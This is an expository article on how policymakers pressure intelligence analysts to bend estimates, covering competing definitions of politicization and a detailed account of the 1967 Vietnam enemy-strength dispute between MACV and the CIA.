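# Politicization of intelligence under pressure from policymakers

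## What intelligence estimates are for and what it means to politicize them

Governments use intelligence agencies to find out what other states and armed groups can do and may intend, and to inform policymakers. Their most formal product is the intelligence estimate, a written judgment, agreed among agencies, about what is true or likely abroad. Politicization means bending such a judgment, or its public use, to serve a policy or political aim.

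In *What They Want to Hear*, Julia Curlee (2026) recalls working as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, two years after the American invasion of Iraq. The briefing on her laptop showed minimal progress and included a graph of rising attacks. A general ordered her out of her seat, deleted the graph and told her to print the rest, because he would be speaking to the president within the hour. She printed it. The account is her own testimony, published twenty-one years later, and she does not name the general.

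Few cases are that crude. Recognizing the others requires knowing how analysts normally reach a judgment and what happens to it before a policymaker (an official or commander who decides policy) receives it.

### From raw report to estimate

Intelligence work begins with collecting raw material, such as a spy's report, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. A report from the field comes with a description of the source and a warning about its reliability, but nobody has yet weighed it against the agencies' other information. Analysts then judge the source, reconcile the report with what they already know, and explain what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Some reports can support a national policy, while others bear only "the weight of a wispy guess", in the words of a CIA veteran quoted by Joshua Rovner (2008) in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*.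 Analysts therefore dislike it when policymakers ask for the raw reports and skip the analysis.

Managers then question the draft and send it back, and on a major subject other agencies have to agree to the text or register their objections. In the United States this coordination produces bitter disputes, and Rovner notes that the agencies often reach consensus by watering down their conclusions and leaving room for dissent in footnotes. The finished text belongs to no single author. Robert Gates, a career analyst who rose to head the CIA, told its analysts in 1992 that they make "a corporate product" and should give up the academic habit of seeing their work as their own. The textbook chapter *How Do I Deal With Politicization?* reprints the passage.

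The wording of an estimate has to convey both how likely an event is and how much confidence the underlying reporting deserves. In the same chapter, a former senior intelligence officer for Latin America recalls that when policymakers asked him what they should do, he would set out three or four options, how each would probably turn out, and how far he trusted the reports behind that assessment. He left the choice to them. Better spying does not remove these doubts. An agency can in principle count another country's missiles, but a foreign leader's intentions may change the week after a spy has reported them correctly. Policymakers, who must act anyway, tend to find the caveats exasperating and sometimes take them for bureaucratic self-protection.

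Analysts deliver their judgments in several forms, from long coordinated papers to the President's Daily Brief, a short selection of the most important judgments for the president and a few others. No law requires the recipients to agree with these judgments or even read them. Sherman Kent, the Yale historian whose 1949 book shaped American intelligence doctrine, thought the analyst's job was to stand behind the people who act and point out the "stubborn fact" they might be neglecting. An estimate serves that purpose only if the analysts were free to write something unwelcome.

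### Three definitions

Rovner, a political scientist, defines politicization as "the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences". He focuses on policymakers because they have most of the power in the relationship.

Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, defines politicization more broadly in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010). He includes any compromise of objectivity for a policy or political aim, whether in the intelligence itself or in how someone uses it. By this definition, a speech that combines accurate reports to create a false impression is politicization, even if no analyst changed a word.

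Jack Davis, another CIA veteran and a teacher of analysts, looked at the document and paid less attention to who had leaned on whom. On his definition an assessment is politicized if the analyst set out to distort facts and judgments for or against a policy, a political body or an ideology. It is also politicized if it shows a "conspicuous, even if unmotivated, disregard for sound tradecraft standards" and comes out similarly distorted. (Tradecraft is the profession's word for its working methods.)

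The three agree on the gross cases and part company on others:

| Case | Rovner | Pillar | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policymaker demands a lower figure and the agency supplies it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A policymaker quotes only the helpful reports in public; the estimate stays as written | Often neglect instead | Yes, if it misleads | No |
| An analyst slants a paper to stop a policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
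| An analyst with no motive ignores the working methods and writes a distorted paper | No | No, unless policy or popular opinion tilted it | Yes, if the lapse is conspicuous |

The second row describes cherry-picking, which Rovner classes by purpose. A leader who picks selectively to show analysts which answers are acceptable is politicizing, while one who merely wants a supporting paper to cite is neglecting the rest. Purpose is hard for an outsider to establish, so Pillar's version is easier to apply, but it also covers a good deal of ordinary political salesmanship.

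*Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) traces the phrase "politicization of intelligence" in English-language books only to the 1970s. By then, the American public expected its intelligence services to answer to it, and the services were advising elected leaders on bitterly contested questions. In 1992 Congress wrote into law that analysis should be objective and "independent of political considerations". Richard Betts, an intelligence scholar whom Warner quotes, calls politicization "a fighting word" but says it also has a harmless sense. Analysts bring a judgment into politics when they present it in a way that engages a policymaker's real concerns, but this does not corrupt the judgment as long as policy did not determine the conclusion.

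### Where the bending starts

Betts also drew the most common distinction, between top-down politicization, which starts with policymakers who want the analysis to fit their policy, and bottom-up politicization, which starts with analysts whose own political views bias their work. Pillar expects the bottom-up kind to be rarer because intelligence officers' self-respect depends partly on their objectivity. Warner is not persuaded, because leaders press analysts even though doing so is also risky and self-defeating for leaders.

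Pressure from above can be direct or indirect. Direct pressure is an explicit demand, promise or threat meant to change a particular judgment, as when American commanders and officials in 1967 insisted on a lower count of enemy forces in Vietnam. Rovner also counts the appointment of compliant intelligence chiefs as direct pressure. Indirect pressure consists of signals, such as repeated questions on one theme, or access for some analysts and coldness toward others. Paul O'Neill, a former US treasury secretary, said that policymakers "don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms" and need only let people know how they want to justify what they have already decided.

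An analyst may also shade a judgment toward what superiors seem to want even when nobody has signalled anything. Some writers class this as bottom-up politicization because the analyst acts alone. A separate name, anticipation, is clearer because the analyst's own politics may play no part.

Rovner describes a loop in which policymakers and analysts grow more suspicious of each other. Policymakers who fear that analysts will leak a damaging estimate start looking for the "right" answer in advance. Analysts take this as proof of manipulation and become more guarded. The loop can begin with an imagined offence on either side.

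He also separates politicization from two other failures. Neglect means that policymakers ignore intelligence or use only the parts that suit them. Excessive harmony means that the two groups trust each other too much to ask hard questions. Israel suffered from excessive harmony before the war of October 1973. Its leaders and its military intelligence service shared a theory, based on a well-placed Egyptian source, that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Front-line commanders were issuing warnings by 24 September, but Israel took no preliminary steps toward mobilization until 5 October, the day before the attack. Israel suffered from neglect in 1982, before it invaded Lebanon. The same service doubted both the prospects of victory and the reliability of Israel's Lebanese militia allies, but according to the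 Israeli general Shlomo Gazit, the prime minister and defence minister did their best to keep its director out of cabinet meetings. The militia went on to massacre people in two refugee camps in West Beirut. Nobody had to force an analyst to change a conclusion in either case, though a reader who knew only the outcomes could easily suspect that somebody had.

### The dispute over distance

Intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about how closely analysts should work with policymakers. Kent favored separation, partly from experience. In 1945 his wartime research branch moved into the State Department, which soon scattered the researchers among its regional policy bureaus, and Kent resigned the next year. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (Davis, 1992) reconstructs his thinking. Kent believed good administration could deal with several drawbacks of placing analysts in policy bureaus,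 such as bosses who wasted their time on trivial questions, but he saw no remedy except separate institutions for the influence of a boss's wishes on the analysis. In return for this separation, analysts were to use every available device to learn what policymakers needed to know.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a Latin American research branch in the new central intelligence organization, attacked the book in a review the same year. He thought Kent's analysts would treat the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and read it aloud, but leaders wanted to know which parts they could change. A forecast that Charles de Gaulle would take power in France in six months was of little use to them. A good analyst would list the factors his return depended on and say how outsiders might influence each. Kendall also objected to the rule that kept analysts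 away from domestic affairs, because it stopped them from considering any American policy other than the one in force. He wanted analysts to write for politically responsible leaders, and said Kent had them working as research assistants to official planners.

Gates took up much of this when he ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986. He complained that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and that they could not be relevant unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Davis taught a course for experienced analysts in those years, and his students regularly invoked Kent's name to resist Gates.

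Kent's followers fear that analysts who get too close to policymakers will start to see what policymakers need them to see, while Kendall and Gates fear that scrupulous analysis will go unread. Kent had both fears. In 1949 he conceded that too much distance was the greater danger, but late in his career he warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" end by serving "power rather than truth". Rovner therefore calls the usual contrast between Kent and Gates a caricature. Davis looked for a postwar debate between Kent and Kendall and found little sign of one, although the familiar account, given in the online journal War on the Rocks, is that the two men defined the postwar argument about intelligence. Most of the quarrelling in the 1940s was about what sort of central agency to build. Kent apparently never thought Kendall's review worth answering, and almost nobody else seems to have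 shared Kendall's view.

Distance from policymakers may not protect intelligence agencies. Rovner argues that leaders with enough at stake in domestic politics will press close and distant agencies alike. Davis accepted the risk of politicization as part of an analyst's job, and thought that analysts who faced no such risk were probably not doing the job.

### The problem of proof

To prove that a judgment was politicized, a critic has to show that the same analysts would have written something different from the same evidence if their superiors had not wanted a particular answer. Showing that the judgment pleased a leader is not enough. Pillar believes that politicization affects most important judgments to some degree, but that critics can prove very few cases because nobody can observe what the analysts would otherwise have written.

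This is made worse because analysts usually judge matters of degree, such as how strong a foreign army is or how closely a regime works with a terrorist group. Pillar compares such a judgment to a sliding lever, though most people imagine a switch with two positions. A single estimate may contain dozens of these judgments, each shaped by several people, and the evidence is often too thin to correct for a slight preference. The judgments can therefore shift slightly without anyone making a false statement.

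Honest error and honest disagreement can look like politicization. In the American Civil War, the detective Allan Pinkerton ran intelligence for General George McClellan, a notoriously cautious commander, and gave him ever-higher counts of a Confederate army that was much smaller than McClellan's. Pinkerton had political ambitions and good reason to please McClellan. But Rovner observes that his counting method was also badly flawed, and he might have given the same figures to a bolder general. In the 1980s, some CIA analysts accused Gates of returning drafts until they were hawkish enough to forward, while his defenders said he was correcting sloppy argument. A heavily edited draft is consistent with either account. Warner adds that people who allege politicization, whichever side they are on, usually have interests of their own, and that politicians sometimes make the charge simply to gain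 ground in a policy dispute.

Rovner proposes a set of tests for identifying politicization. The best evidence is a paper trail showing that policymakers pressed for a particular finding, but this is rare because they have good reason to avoid leaving one. Without it, he looks for three things together: accusations from several independent sources, a sudden departure from normal methods, and a text from which uncertainty or inconvenient views have been conspicuously removed. These tests are sensible, but they tend to miss discreet pressure. They would not detect pressure that only one analyst noticed, or most cases in which analysts anticipate what policymakers want and adjust their findings to suit.

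Curlee's story also fails them, since it rests on one witness. It is still valuable because, if her memory is accurate, the counterfactual was on the laptop until the general deleted it, and hardly any other case offers such a direct comparison.

The same question arises for officials who judge the safety of a weapons plant, a reactor or an AI system, because they too give uncertain judgments of degree to superiors who may already want to go ahead. When such an official reports that a risk is acceptable, an outsider has the same difficulty telling whether the official reached that finding because of the evidence or because somebody wanted it.

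## Changing a number by changing what is counted: the Vietnam order-of-battle dispute

American intelligence agencies spent most of 1967 arguing about how many enemy fighters there were in South Vietnam. General William Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), kept the order of battle, the official count of an enemy's forces by type and unit. MACV put the total at just under 300,000, while many CIA analysts thought the true number was nearer 500,000. In November the agencies agreed on an estimate close to MACV's total, mainly by no longer giving a number for part-time militia. A libel trial in the 1980s made much of the correspondence public, so historians can follow the bargaining almost day by day.

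### Adams and the captured documents

Samuel Adams joined the CIA in 1963 and began working on Vietnam in August 1965, first studying the morale of the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in the South. Robert Sinclair (2006), who sat at the next desk, recalls him in *A Review of Who the Hell Are We Fighting?* as brilliant, obsessive and untidy. Adams found that Viet Cong soldiers were deserting in huge numbers. Given these desertions and the enemy deaths that American units reported after each action, it was hard to see how the Viet Cong could keep fighting for long. Adams concluded from captured documents that the Viet Cong were two or even three times as numerous as the official charts showed, and so could absorb the losses.

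By December 1966, after visiting Vietnam and studying the raw reports at length, he had put the total at 600,000, according to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. The CIA commissioned that history from Harold Ford, one of its retired officers.

MACV's count at the time covered four kinds of people:

- regular soldiers, both North Vietnamese and Viet Cong, with their support troops
- guerrillas
- the self-defense and secret self-defense militia
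- political cadres, who ran the communists' shadow government in the South

The regulars caused the least disagreement at first. The problem was the "irregulars", a category that covered both guerrillas and militia. MACV listed 112,760 of them and had not changed the figure for more than a year and a half. George Allen, a CIA analyst who had earlier worked for military intelligence, recognized it as little more than a guess his own team had made in Saigon in 1962. In January 1967 the CIA's estimating office told the agency's director that the number of irregulars had probably grown to between 250,000 and 300,000.

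Ford shows that many others in early 1967 also thought MACV's total was too low, though Adams later presented himself as a lone voice. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, advised in January that the total should be raised and perhaps doubled. In May the CIA told the State Department that the real total was probably around 500,000. Some of MACV's own officers agreed. An annotated bibliography of the dispute by Edwin Moïse, a historian of the war, lists a study of 18 May 1967 in which MACV and the South Vietnamese general staff greatly raised their figures for guerrillas and militia. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen in July that he shared the 500,000 estimate but that "our hands are tied".

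Hawkins's superior, General Joseph McChristian, left Vietnam at about the beginning of June. In an interview for the Lyndon Johnson presidential library, Adams (1984) said that until then people had disputed only how many people were in each category, not which categories to count. He said that McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, began arguing for removing the militia from the count practically on the day he took over. Moïse's list supports this timing, as it includes a message Adams wrote to Saigon on 2 June rejecting the idea.

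### MACV's case

There were respectable reasons for leaving the militia out of the count. CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), prepared after Adams published his charges, distinguishes an order of battle from an estimate. Analysts add a unit to an order of battle only on hard proof, such as prisoners or a set number of documents from the unit's headquarters, so the count runs low and lags behind events. An estimate fills the known gaps with reasoned judgment and is usually much higher. A commander planning operations can use a strict list of the units he may have to fight, and part-time village militia could hardly meet that standard of proof.

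MACV's officers also argued that the militia were too shapeless to classify, that hard intelligence on them was scarce, and that they mattered little to the enemy's war effort. American military doctrine since the Second World War had concentrated on regular formations. A total that combines part-time villagers with full-time infantry is of little use to a general preparing for the next battle. The CIA conceded that MACV's definition was reasonable for the combat threat, and said that a total would have been deficient without text explaining how much weaker a militia unit was than a main-force unit. Adams had trouble getting his colleagues to agree on such wording.

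The CIA did not think Adams had proved his numbers either. According to the same statement, his peers and superiors generally believed that a conclusive challenge to MACV needed considerably more research. They accepted that the order of battle was too low but could not say by how much with anything like Adams's confidence. In June 1966 the agency had still been telling policymakers that MACV's figures were broadly accurate, though looser rules of proof might raise them by a third. The 1975 statement is a defence against Adams, and Carver checked it, so it is hardly neutral. But R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysis in 1967, also told Ford's office that the higher figure rested on "spongy" evidence and a complicated method. Smith also remembered that soldiers reacted badly to civilians telling an army in the field that it had miscounted the people who were killing its men.

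Adams answered that the militia were doing some of the killing. Their main job was to lay mines and booby traps, which by his figures caused 33 percent of American casualties in Vietnam, compared with about 3 percent in the Second World War. He thought the militia had probably laid most of them. He also pointed out that the communists listed the militia on their own army's personnel rosters.

Each side had a defensible view of who was a soldier, but MACV's timing weakened its case. MACV had counted the militia for years while the figure was old and small, and proposed to stop only after its own staff and the CIA had found that the figure should be much larger. Its argument in the summer of 1967 that part-time villagers did not belong in an order of battle would have applied equally in 1965.

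### Abrams's cable and the bargaining in Saigon

On 20 August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Earle Wheeler, about the coming estimate. Abrams wrote that the enemy total would be 420,000 to 431,000 with the militia included, while MACV had been telling the press about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and he warned that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted the militia figures left out.

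The word "erroneous" suggests that Abrams may have feared the press would mistake a corrected count for a stronger enemy, and the press might well have done so. MACV could have addressed that risk by publishing the old and new figures side by side with an explanation, but it did the opposite. About a week later Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Wheeler that the militia must not be mentioned at all. According to Moïse's summary of the cable, Sharp reasoned that readers would otherwise work out what the total would have been.

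MACV had been saying for some time that the enemy was suffering heavy losses, and in mid-1967 it predicted a "crossover point" at which those losses would exceed enemy replacements. A higher estimate of enemy strength would have undermined that prediction and embarrassed the Johnson administration, which was by then trying hard to show the public that the war was going well.

Richard Helms, the CIA director, had meanwhile ordered a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), which the agencies write on a single urgent question. The military analysts would not accept an early draft in June that drew on Adams's work, and Helms told both sides to agree on a figure. When they failed, he sent Carver to Saigon in September with a team that included Adams and analysts from other agencies.

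On 10 September Carver cabled Helms that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders", and that Westmoreland had in effect imposed a ceiling of 300,000. According to Carver's cables, Davidson called MACV's figures a final offer and accused Carver of impugning his integrity. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program under Westmoreland and was close to President Johnson, lectured Carver for an hour. Komer said nobody should put a number on the irregulars because the result would be "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Allen remembered Komer telling Carver over dinner that the true figure did not matter because somebody in the State Department would leak it.

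After three days Carver gave way, and on 13 September he proposed a deal to Westmoreland under which the estimate would describe the militia in words but give no number for them. In his cable to Helms he called this a "major concession", a phrase Adams quoted for years. The parties signed the next day. Adams was furious, and Allen considered resigning.

Participants disagreed about whether Helms ordered the retreat. Adams and Komer said he did, and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers dates the order to 11 September. CIA flatly denied that any cable containing such an order existed, Carver said the deal was his own idea, and Ford found no order in the files. Carver may not have needed one. Helms told Ford in 1992 that Carver already knew his views, that the agencies had to agree and that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". Helms was already fighting the military over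 whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and Powers believes he did not want a second fight.

### What dropping a category does to the total

A table in the 1975 statement lists the figures for each category at four stages. Ford gives some of the same numbers, with differences discussed below.

| Category | Washington draft, August 1967 | MACV's position | Saigon agreement, September | Final SNIE, November |
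|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces (regulars) | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| **Military subtotal** | 221,000–281,000 | 213,000 | 224,000–249,000 | 223,000–248,000 |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
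| Militia and "assault youth" | 120,000 | no number | no number | no number |
| **Total** | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

If an editor deletes the militia row from the August draft, the total falls from 431,000–491,000 to 311,000–371,000. If the editor then moves the political cadre outside the count of military forces, the headline total falls to 221,000–281,000. All three totals rest on the same evidence about the enemy and the same estimate for each category they include.

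Between the August draft and the final SNIE, the lower end of the total fell by 133,000 and the upper end by 158,000. Removing the militia from the count accounts for 120,000 of each drop, about nine-tenths of the first and three-quarters of the second. The rest came from ordinary haggling over the other rows.

The same device can also hide an increase. In May 1967 MACV's order of battle stood at 292,000, including the militia. In September MACV proposed a total of 298,000 without them. Adding back the 120,000 militia would have brought MACV's own total to 418,000, close to the figure in Abrams's cable. The enemy had grown by some 126,000, or 43 percent, under the old counting rule, but the published total would rise by only 6,000.

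MACV's claim that nobody could put a number on the militia also looks weaker given the working papers. Adams said that everyone more or less agreed on 120,000. Moïse cites an August 1967 table, apparently from the Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's intelligence arm), that lists 95,000 self-defense and 25,000 secret self-defense militia, also a total of 120,000. The figure could still have been unreliable despite this agreement, and CIA maintained that nobody had high confidence in it. But the agencies were not very sure of their numbers for guerrillas or support troops either, yet they gave ranges for both.

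Ford describes the final SNIE as a further defeat for the CIA. He puts its military total at 208,000 at most, substantially below the 249,000 agreed in Saigon and nearly 100,000 below an estimate of July 1966. His figure adds the regulars to the upper figure for guerrillas but omits the support troops. Including them gives a range of 223,000 to 248,000, only 1,000 below the Saigon agreement at either end. War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* (2015) repeats the 208,000 and accuses the military of going back on the deal, but the table gives that accusation little support, and the retreat had already happened in September.

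In its 1975 statement defending the bargain, CIA denied that the delegation had accepted "the military's numbers" and argued that the final military figures fell within the ranges Washington had used in August. That was true only of the subtotal and the guerrillas. The figure for regulars was 3,000 below Washington's, and the new range for support troops only touched the bottom of the old one. MACV did accept a higher military subtotal than it had wanted, but the lower end of the overall total was exactly the 298,000 that MACV had brought to the negotiations.

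The agencies issued SNIE 14.3-67 on 13 November 1967. SNIE 14.3-67 described the militia's work, stated that the militia might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966, and warned that the whole communist organization was considerably larger than its military force. CIA cited these passages as evidence that it had suppressed nothing. Ford, who spent decades writing and managing such estimates, replies that senior readers take in the precise numbers at the front and that caveats at the back have much less effect. Both descriptions are accurate. A close reader could learn that a large group was missing from the count but would not find a current number for it.

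The public got less information. In November MACV announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. Paul Walsh of the CIA had seen a draft of the press briefing in October and protested that it implied the Americans had previously overestimated the guerrillas. He called it one of the greatest "snow jobs" since Potemkin built his village. MACV had recalculated its past totals under the new definitions, which is the proper way to preserve a trend when a counting rule changes. But this works only if the recalculated figures are sound, and Moïse finds the resulting graph of enemy strength since 1964 "really unbelievable".

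### Did the low count cause the surprise at Tet?

On 30 January 1968, at the start of the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacking most of South Vietnam's cities at almost the same time. Within two days they struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals and entered the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon. Adams's supporters have argued that the low count left the United States unprepared.

Some evidence supports this. The agencies' review of their own performance found that estimates of enemy losses and recruitment had "degraded our image of the enemy", and that most commanders thought the enemy incapable of carrying out the plans in its documents. Two weeks into the offensive, Carver suspected that secret self-defense militia and assault youth, whom he had agreed not to count, had caused much of the trouble in the cities.

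The warnings also failed for other reasons. In November and December, the CIA's Saigon station sent three papers predicting an all-out offensive. Analysts at headquarters rejected them, and Carver told the White House that the papers' assumptions seemed questionable. Most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts still believed the higher numbers, but they dismissed the warnings because they thought Hanoi was committed to a long war of attrition and would not gamble. A correct count would have shown the forces the enemy had available, but not that the enemy meant to use them all at once during a holiday.

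President Johnson may not have been deceived about the count either. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA analyst, had the impression that Helms had discussed it with Johnson and that Johnson knew the official figure might be too low. Moïse also thinks the president knew things that MACV's reports left out. The public did not know them, and had heard Westmoreland say in November that the enemy's strength was steadily declining. The low count probably contributed more to the political shock of Tet than to the military surprise.

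The fighting also let critics check whether MACV's figures were consistent. MACV estimated that 77,000 enemy troops had taken part and that 38,600 had died. A CIA officer pointed out that at 1.5 wounded for each man killed, casualties would exceed the entire attacking force (38,600 dead plus 57,900 wounded is 96,500). Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, did a similar calculation at a briefing for the president's outside advisers on 25 March. As Adams retold it, the briefer claimed 80,000 killed from a force of 240,000 and accepted three seriously wounded for every death. That made 320,000 casualties, and Goldberg asked who the Americans were still fighting. The calculation proves that the figures were inconsistent, but not whether MACV had counted too few of the living or too many of the dead, and the CIA suspected both.

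After Tet the CIA withdrew from the compromise. By May 1968 it put the enemy at between 450,000 and 600,000, while MACV and the Defense Intelligence Agency held to 280,000–330,000. They never settled the difference. Part of it concerned regular soldiers, whom everyone agreed to count. According to a March 1968 White House memorandum that Moïse cites, the CIA by then thought there had been 142,000 enemy combat troops the previous November, rather than the agreed 118,000.

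James Wirtz, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, doubts the CIA's totals because the Viet Cong force that attacked at Tet seems too small for them to have been right, according to War on the Rocks. Carver similarly argued that an enemy as strong as Adams claimed should have been able to follow up the offensive. Neither argument is strong evidence against a high estimate of part-time militia, who could lay mines around their villages without being fit to storm a city. The same article also reports that local Viet Cong officials may have inflated the figures in the documents Adams used, to persuade their superiors that they had met their recruitment targets. Adams's estimate of 600,000 would then be too high, but MACV's reasons for wanting a figure below 300,000 would be no better.

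### Westmoreland v. CBS

Adams complained to the CIA's inspector general in May 1968, but the inspector general and a senior review board both rejected his charges. He resigned in 1973 and took his case to *Harper's* magazine in 1975. On 23 January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy: A Vietnam Deception*, which repeated his account of the dropped categories and added a charge that MACV had understated North Vietnamese infiltration for about five months before Tet. Westmoreland sued Adams, CBS and several of its employees for libel.

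The trial opened in New York in October 1984. Davidson, Carver and Westmoreland testified that autumn, as did Daniel Graham, who had run MACV's estimates as a colonel. CBS began its defence in January 1985. McChristian and Hawkins, the two officers formerly responsible for MACV's count, said they had known at the time that the true number was almost certainly much higher than 300,000, and that the ceiling was political. Allen called MACV's position a "prostitution of intelligence". He also told Ford that Graham had privately admitted never believing the official figure. The evidence for that admission is Allen's account, and Graham told Congress in 1975 that all the estimates, including MACV's, had been too high.

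Testimony from less senior witnesses is harder to explain as a dispute over definitions. According to Moïse's summaries of their sworn statements, Marshall Lynn, who counted enemy supply units, was ordered in late August or early September 1967 to lower his estimates. Norman House reported pressure against recognizing new enemy units in the northern provinces. Joseph Stumpf, a CIA analyst who went out to check MACV's recruitment figures that December, found that command pressure was forcing them down. Nobody had proposed dropping supply units or new regular units from the order of battle. If these men were right, MACV was lowering the counts in categories it kept as well as removing one it disliked.

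Westmoreland withdrew the suit before the jury reached a verdict, so no court ruled on whether MACV had falsified its figures. Sinclair, following a biography of Adams by Adams's godson, says Westmoreland withdrew when it became clear that he was losing. Moïse criticizes the program for giving little time to people who denied any distortion, and for assuming that the White House did not know whatever MACV omitted. He still judges that the witnesses CBS featured were the ones describing events accurately.

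### Disagreement or politicization

Wirtz holds that the dispute arose because a field command and a civilian agency defined enemy combatants differently, so they asked different questions and got different answers. Moïse calls that a misunderstanding and thinks the command deliberately distorted its estimates. He dismisses as preposterous Wirtz's suggestion that MACV's count of combat forces may even have been too large. Ford concludes that senior officers let fear of political embarrassment derail an objective assessment. He also faults the CIA's leaders, who "gave in." Ford knew Adams and was a close friend of both Komer and the CIA's Vietnam analysts, but he criticizes his own agency harshly and prints the testimony that contradicts him.

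Wirtz's explanation accounts well for the gap in early 1967, when the two sides used different methods and there was some honest confusion about categories, but it cannot explain the ceiling. Analysts applying a definition decide whom to include and then derive the total from the evidence. MACV's staff had the total first and, by Hawkins's account, were under orders to stay within it. The documentary evidence, which Rovner looks for first, is unusually good in this case. Abrams and Sharp gave their reasons in cables, and Carver reported the ceiling while he was still fighting it. Moïse and Ford make the stronger case about MACV.

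The CIA's part is less clear. Smith said it would have been dishonest to insist on a high figure with such weak evidence, and he may have been sincere. When Adams finally got to see him, Helms asked whether he was supposed to take on the whole military. He added that he could have told the White House there were a million more Viet Cong without changing policy in the slightest.

Hawkins would have found it harder than either of them to claim that he believed the official number. In 1982 he explained that he had accepted it by telling himself that his own higher figures might be wrong, and that in any case it was his superiors' war and they would bear the consequences.

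## Why leaders press for an estimate they could ignore

In an endorsement of Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2015), James Wirtz asks why leaders who are free to disregard unwelcome estimates would press analysts to change them. Leaders can consult their own advisers instead, and altering an estimate risks a scandal and can damage relations with the agencies for years. In 1967, for example, President Johnson could have let the CIA publish its higher count of the enemy and carried on with the Vietnam War.

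Neglect of intelligence is easier to explain than pressure on the agencies, because people with firm beliefs tend to discount evidence against them. Rovner traces pressure, the riskier act, to domestic politics. In his oversell model, leaders press the agencies because they need their public support to sell a contested policy.

### From commitment to pressure

The sequence starts when a leader publicly commits to a policy. Opponents can then call it weakness if the leader abandons the policy. If an estimate contradicts the policy, the leader can follow the estimate and look irresolute, or dismiss it and look irrational. The same estimate would have done little harm before the announcement.

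An intelligence agency's dissent does a leader serious political harm only if someone at home can punish the leader for it. Rovner uses the term "critical constituency" for any domestic group able to defeat the policy or end the leader's career. Voters can remove a president, a legislature can withhold money, and a party can back a rival. A small single-issue group can also do damage, because its members care enough to lobby harder than everyone else. A leader can tolerate a dissenting agency unless such a group is paying attention and objects.

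A leader who faces such a group tries to show that everyone who knows the facts agrees with the policy. Generals and diplomats can help, but intelligence agencies hold secrets, so a leader can hint at decisive evidence without producing it. The agencies also have a reputation for standing outside party politics. Glenn Hastedt, a political scientist whom Rovner quotes, writes that public intelligence takes on "an oracle quality". In 2006, for example, one leaked assessment concluded that American forces had little control over a large part of western Iraq, and another that the war was helping terrorists recruit. Both arguments had been public for months, but they became front-page news once readers learned that intelligence agencies agreed.

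A leader presses an intelligence agency to agree because open disagreement would give the leader's critics their best evidence, and a heavily qualified estimate would help the leader little more. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his book, Rovner says that people trying to win political arguments "cannot abide estimates that are hedging or inconclusive".

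How bluntly a leader presses for an estimate depends on the stakes and the time available. Hints work slowly, so Rovner expects leaders to make explicit demands when their commitment to a policy is firm, the opposition might win and a decision is near. A leader could instead appoint a compliant intelligence chief. Bollfrass, in *How does intelligence become politicized?*, calls personnel decisions a powerful tool, but Rovner expects leaders to avoid such an appointment while the public is watching, because the motive would be obvious.

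The model gives four combinations:

| | No group at home threatens the policy | A critical constituency threatens the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No firm public commitment** | The leader accepts or ignores the estimate (Johnson, 1964) | The leader can still change the policy, and accepts or ignores the estimate (Nixon, January to mid-March 1969) |
| **Firm public commitment** | The leader can tolerate dissent, and accepts or ignores the estimate | The leader presses the agencies to agree (Johnson, 1967; Nixon, from mid-March 1969) |

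The model also assumes that the agencies disagree with the policy, or that the leader suspects they do, because a leader who already has their support has no reason to press them.

### One president, two responses

Rovner tests the model on six cases in three pairs. The first pair compares Johnson in 1964 with Johnson in 1967. Intelligence undercut his strategy in the same war both times, but he responded differently, so Rovner looks for what had changed. The second pair compares Richard Nixon in 1969 with Gerald Ford in 1976. They had very different attitudes to intelligence, yet both administrations pressed for more alarming estimates of the Soviet Union, so Rovner looks for what they had in common. The third pair compares the American and British governments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also checks the order of events within each case, because pressure that began before any commitment,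 or without any opposition, would count against the model.

In 1964 Johnson asked for an analysis of the reasons for intervening in Vietnam, chiefly the domino theory, the belief that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbors would follow. The Board of National Estimates, which then oversaw the writing of estimates, rejected the theory and told him that the American position in Asia did not depend on defending South Vietnam. The White House ignored the Board and did not try to change its mind. Johnson kept warning publicly about "the future of Southeast Asia as a whole". At the start of 1964 only 37 percent of Americans were paying more than fleeting attention to Vietnam, Congress deferred to the president on foreign policy, and there was no serious antiwar movement. By 1967 Johnson had staked his presidency on wearing the enemy down, Congress and the public were skeptical, and the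 antiwar movement was growing. Rovner argues that his administration could no longer risk a dissent over enemy numbers.

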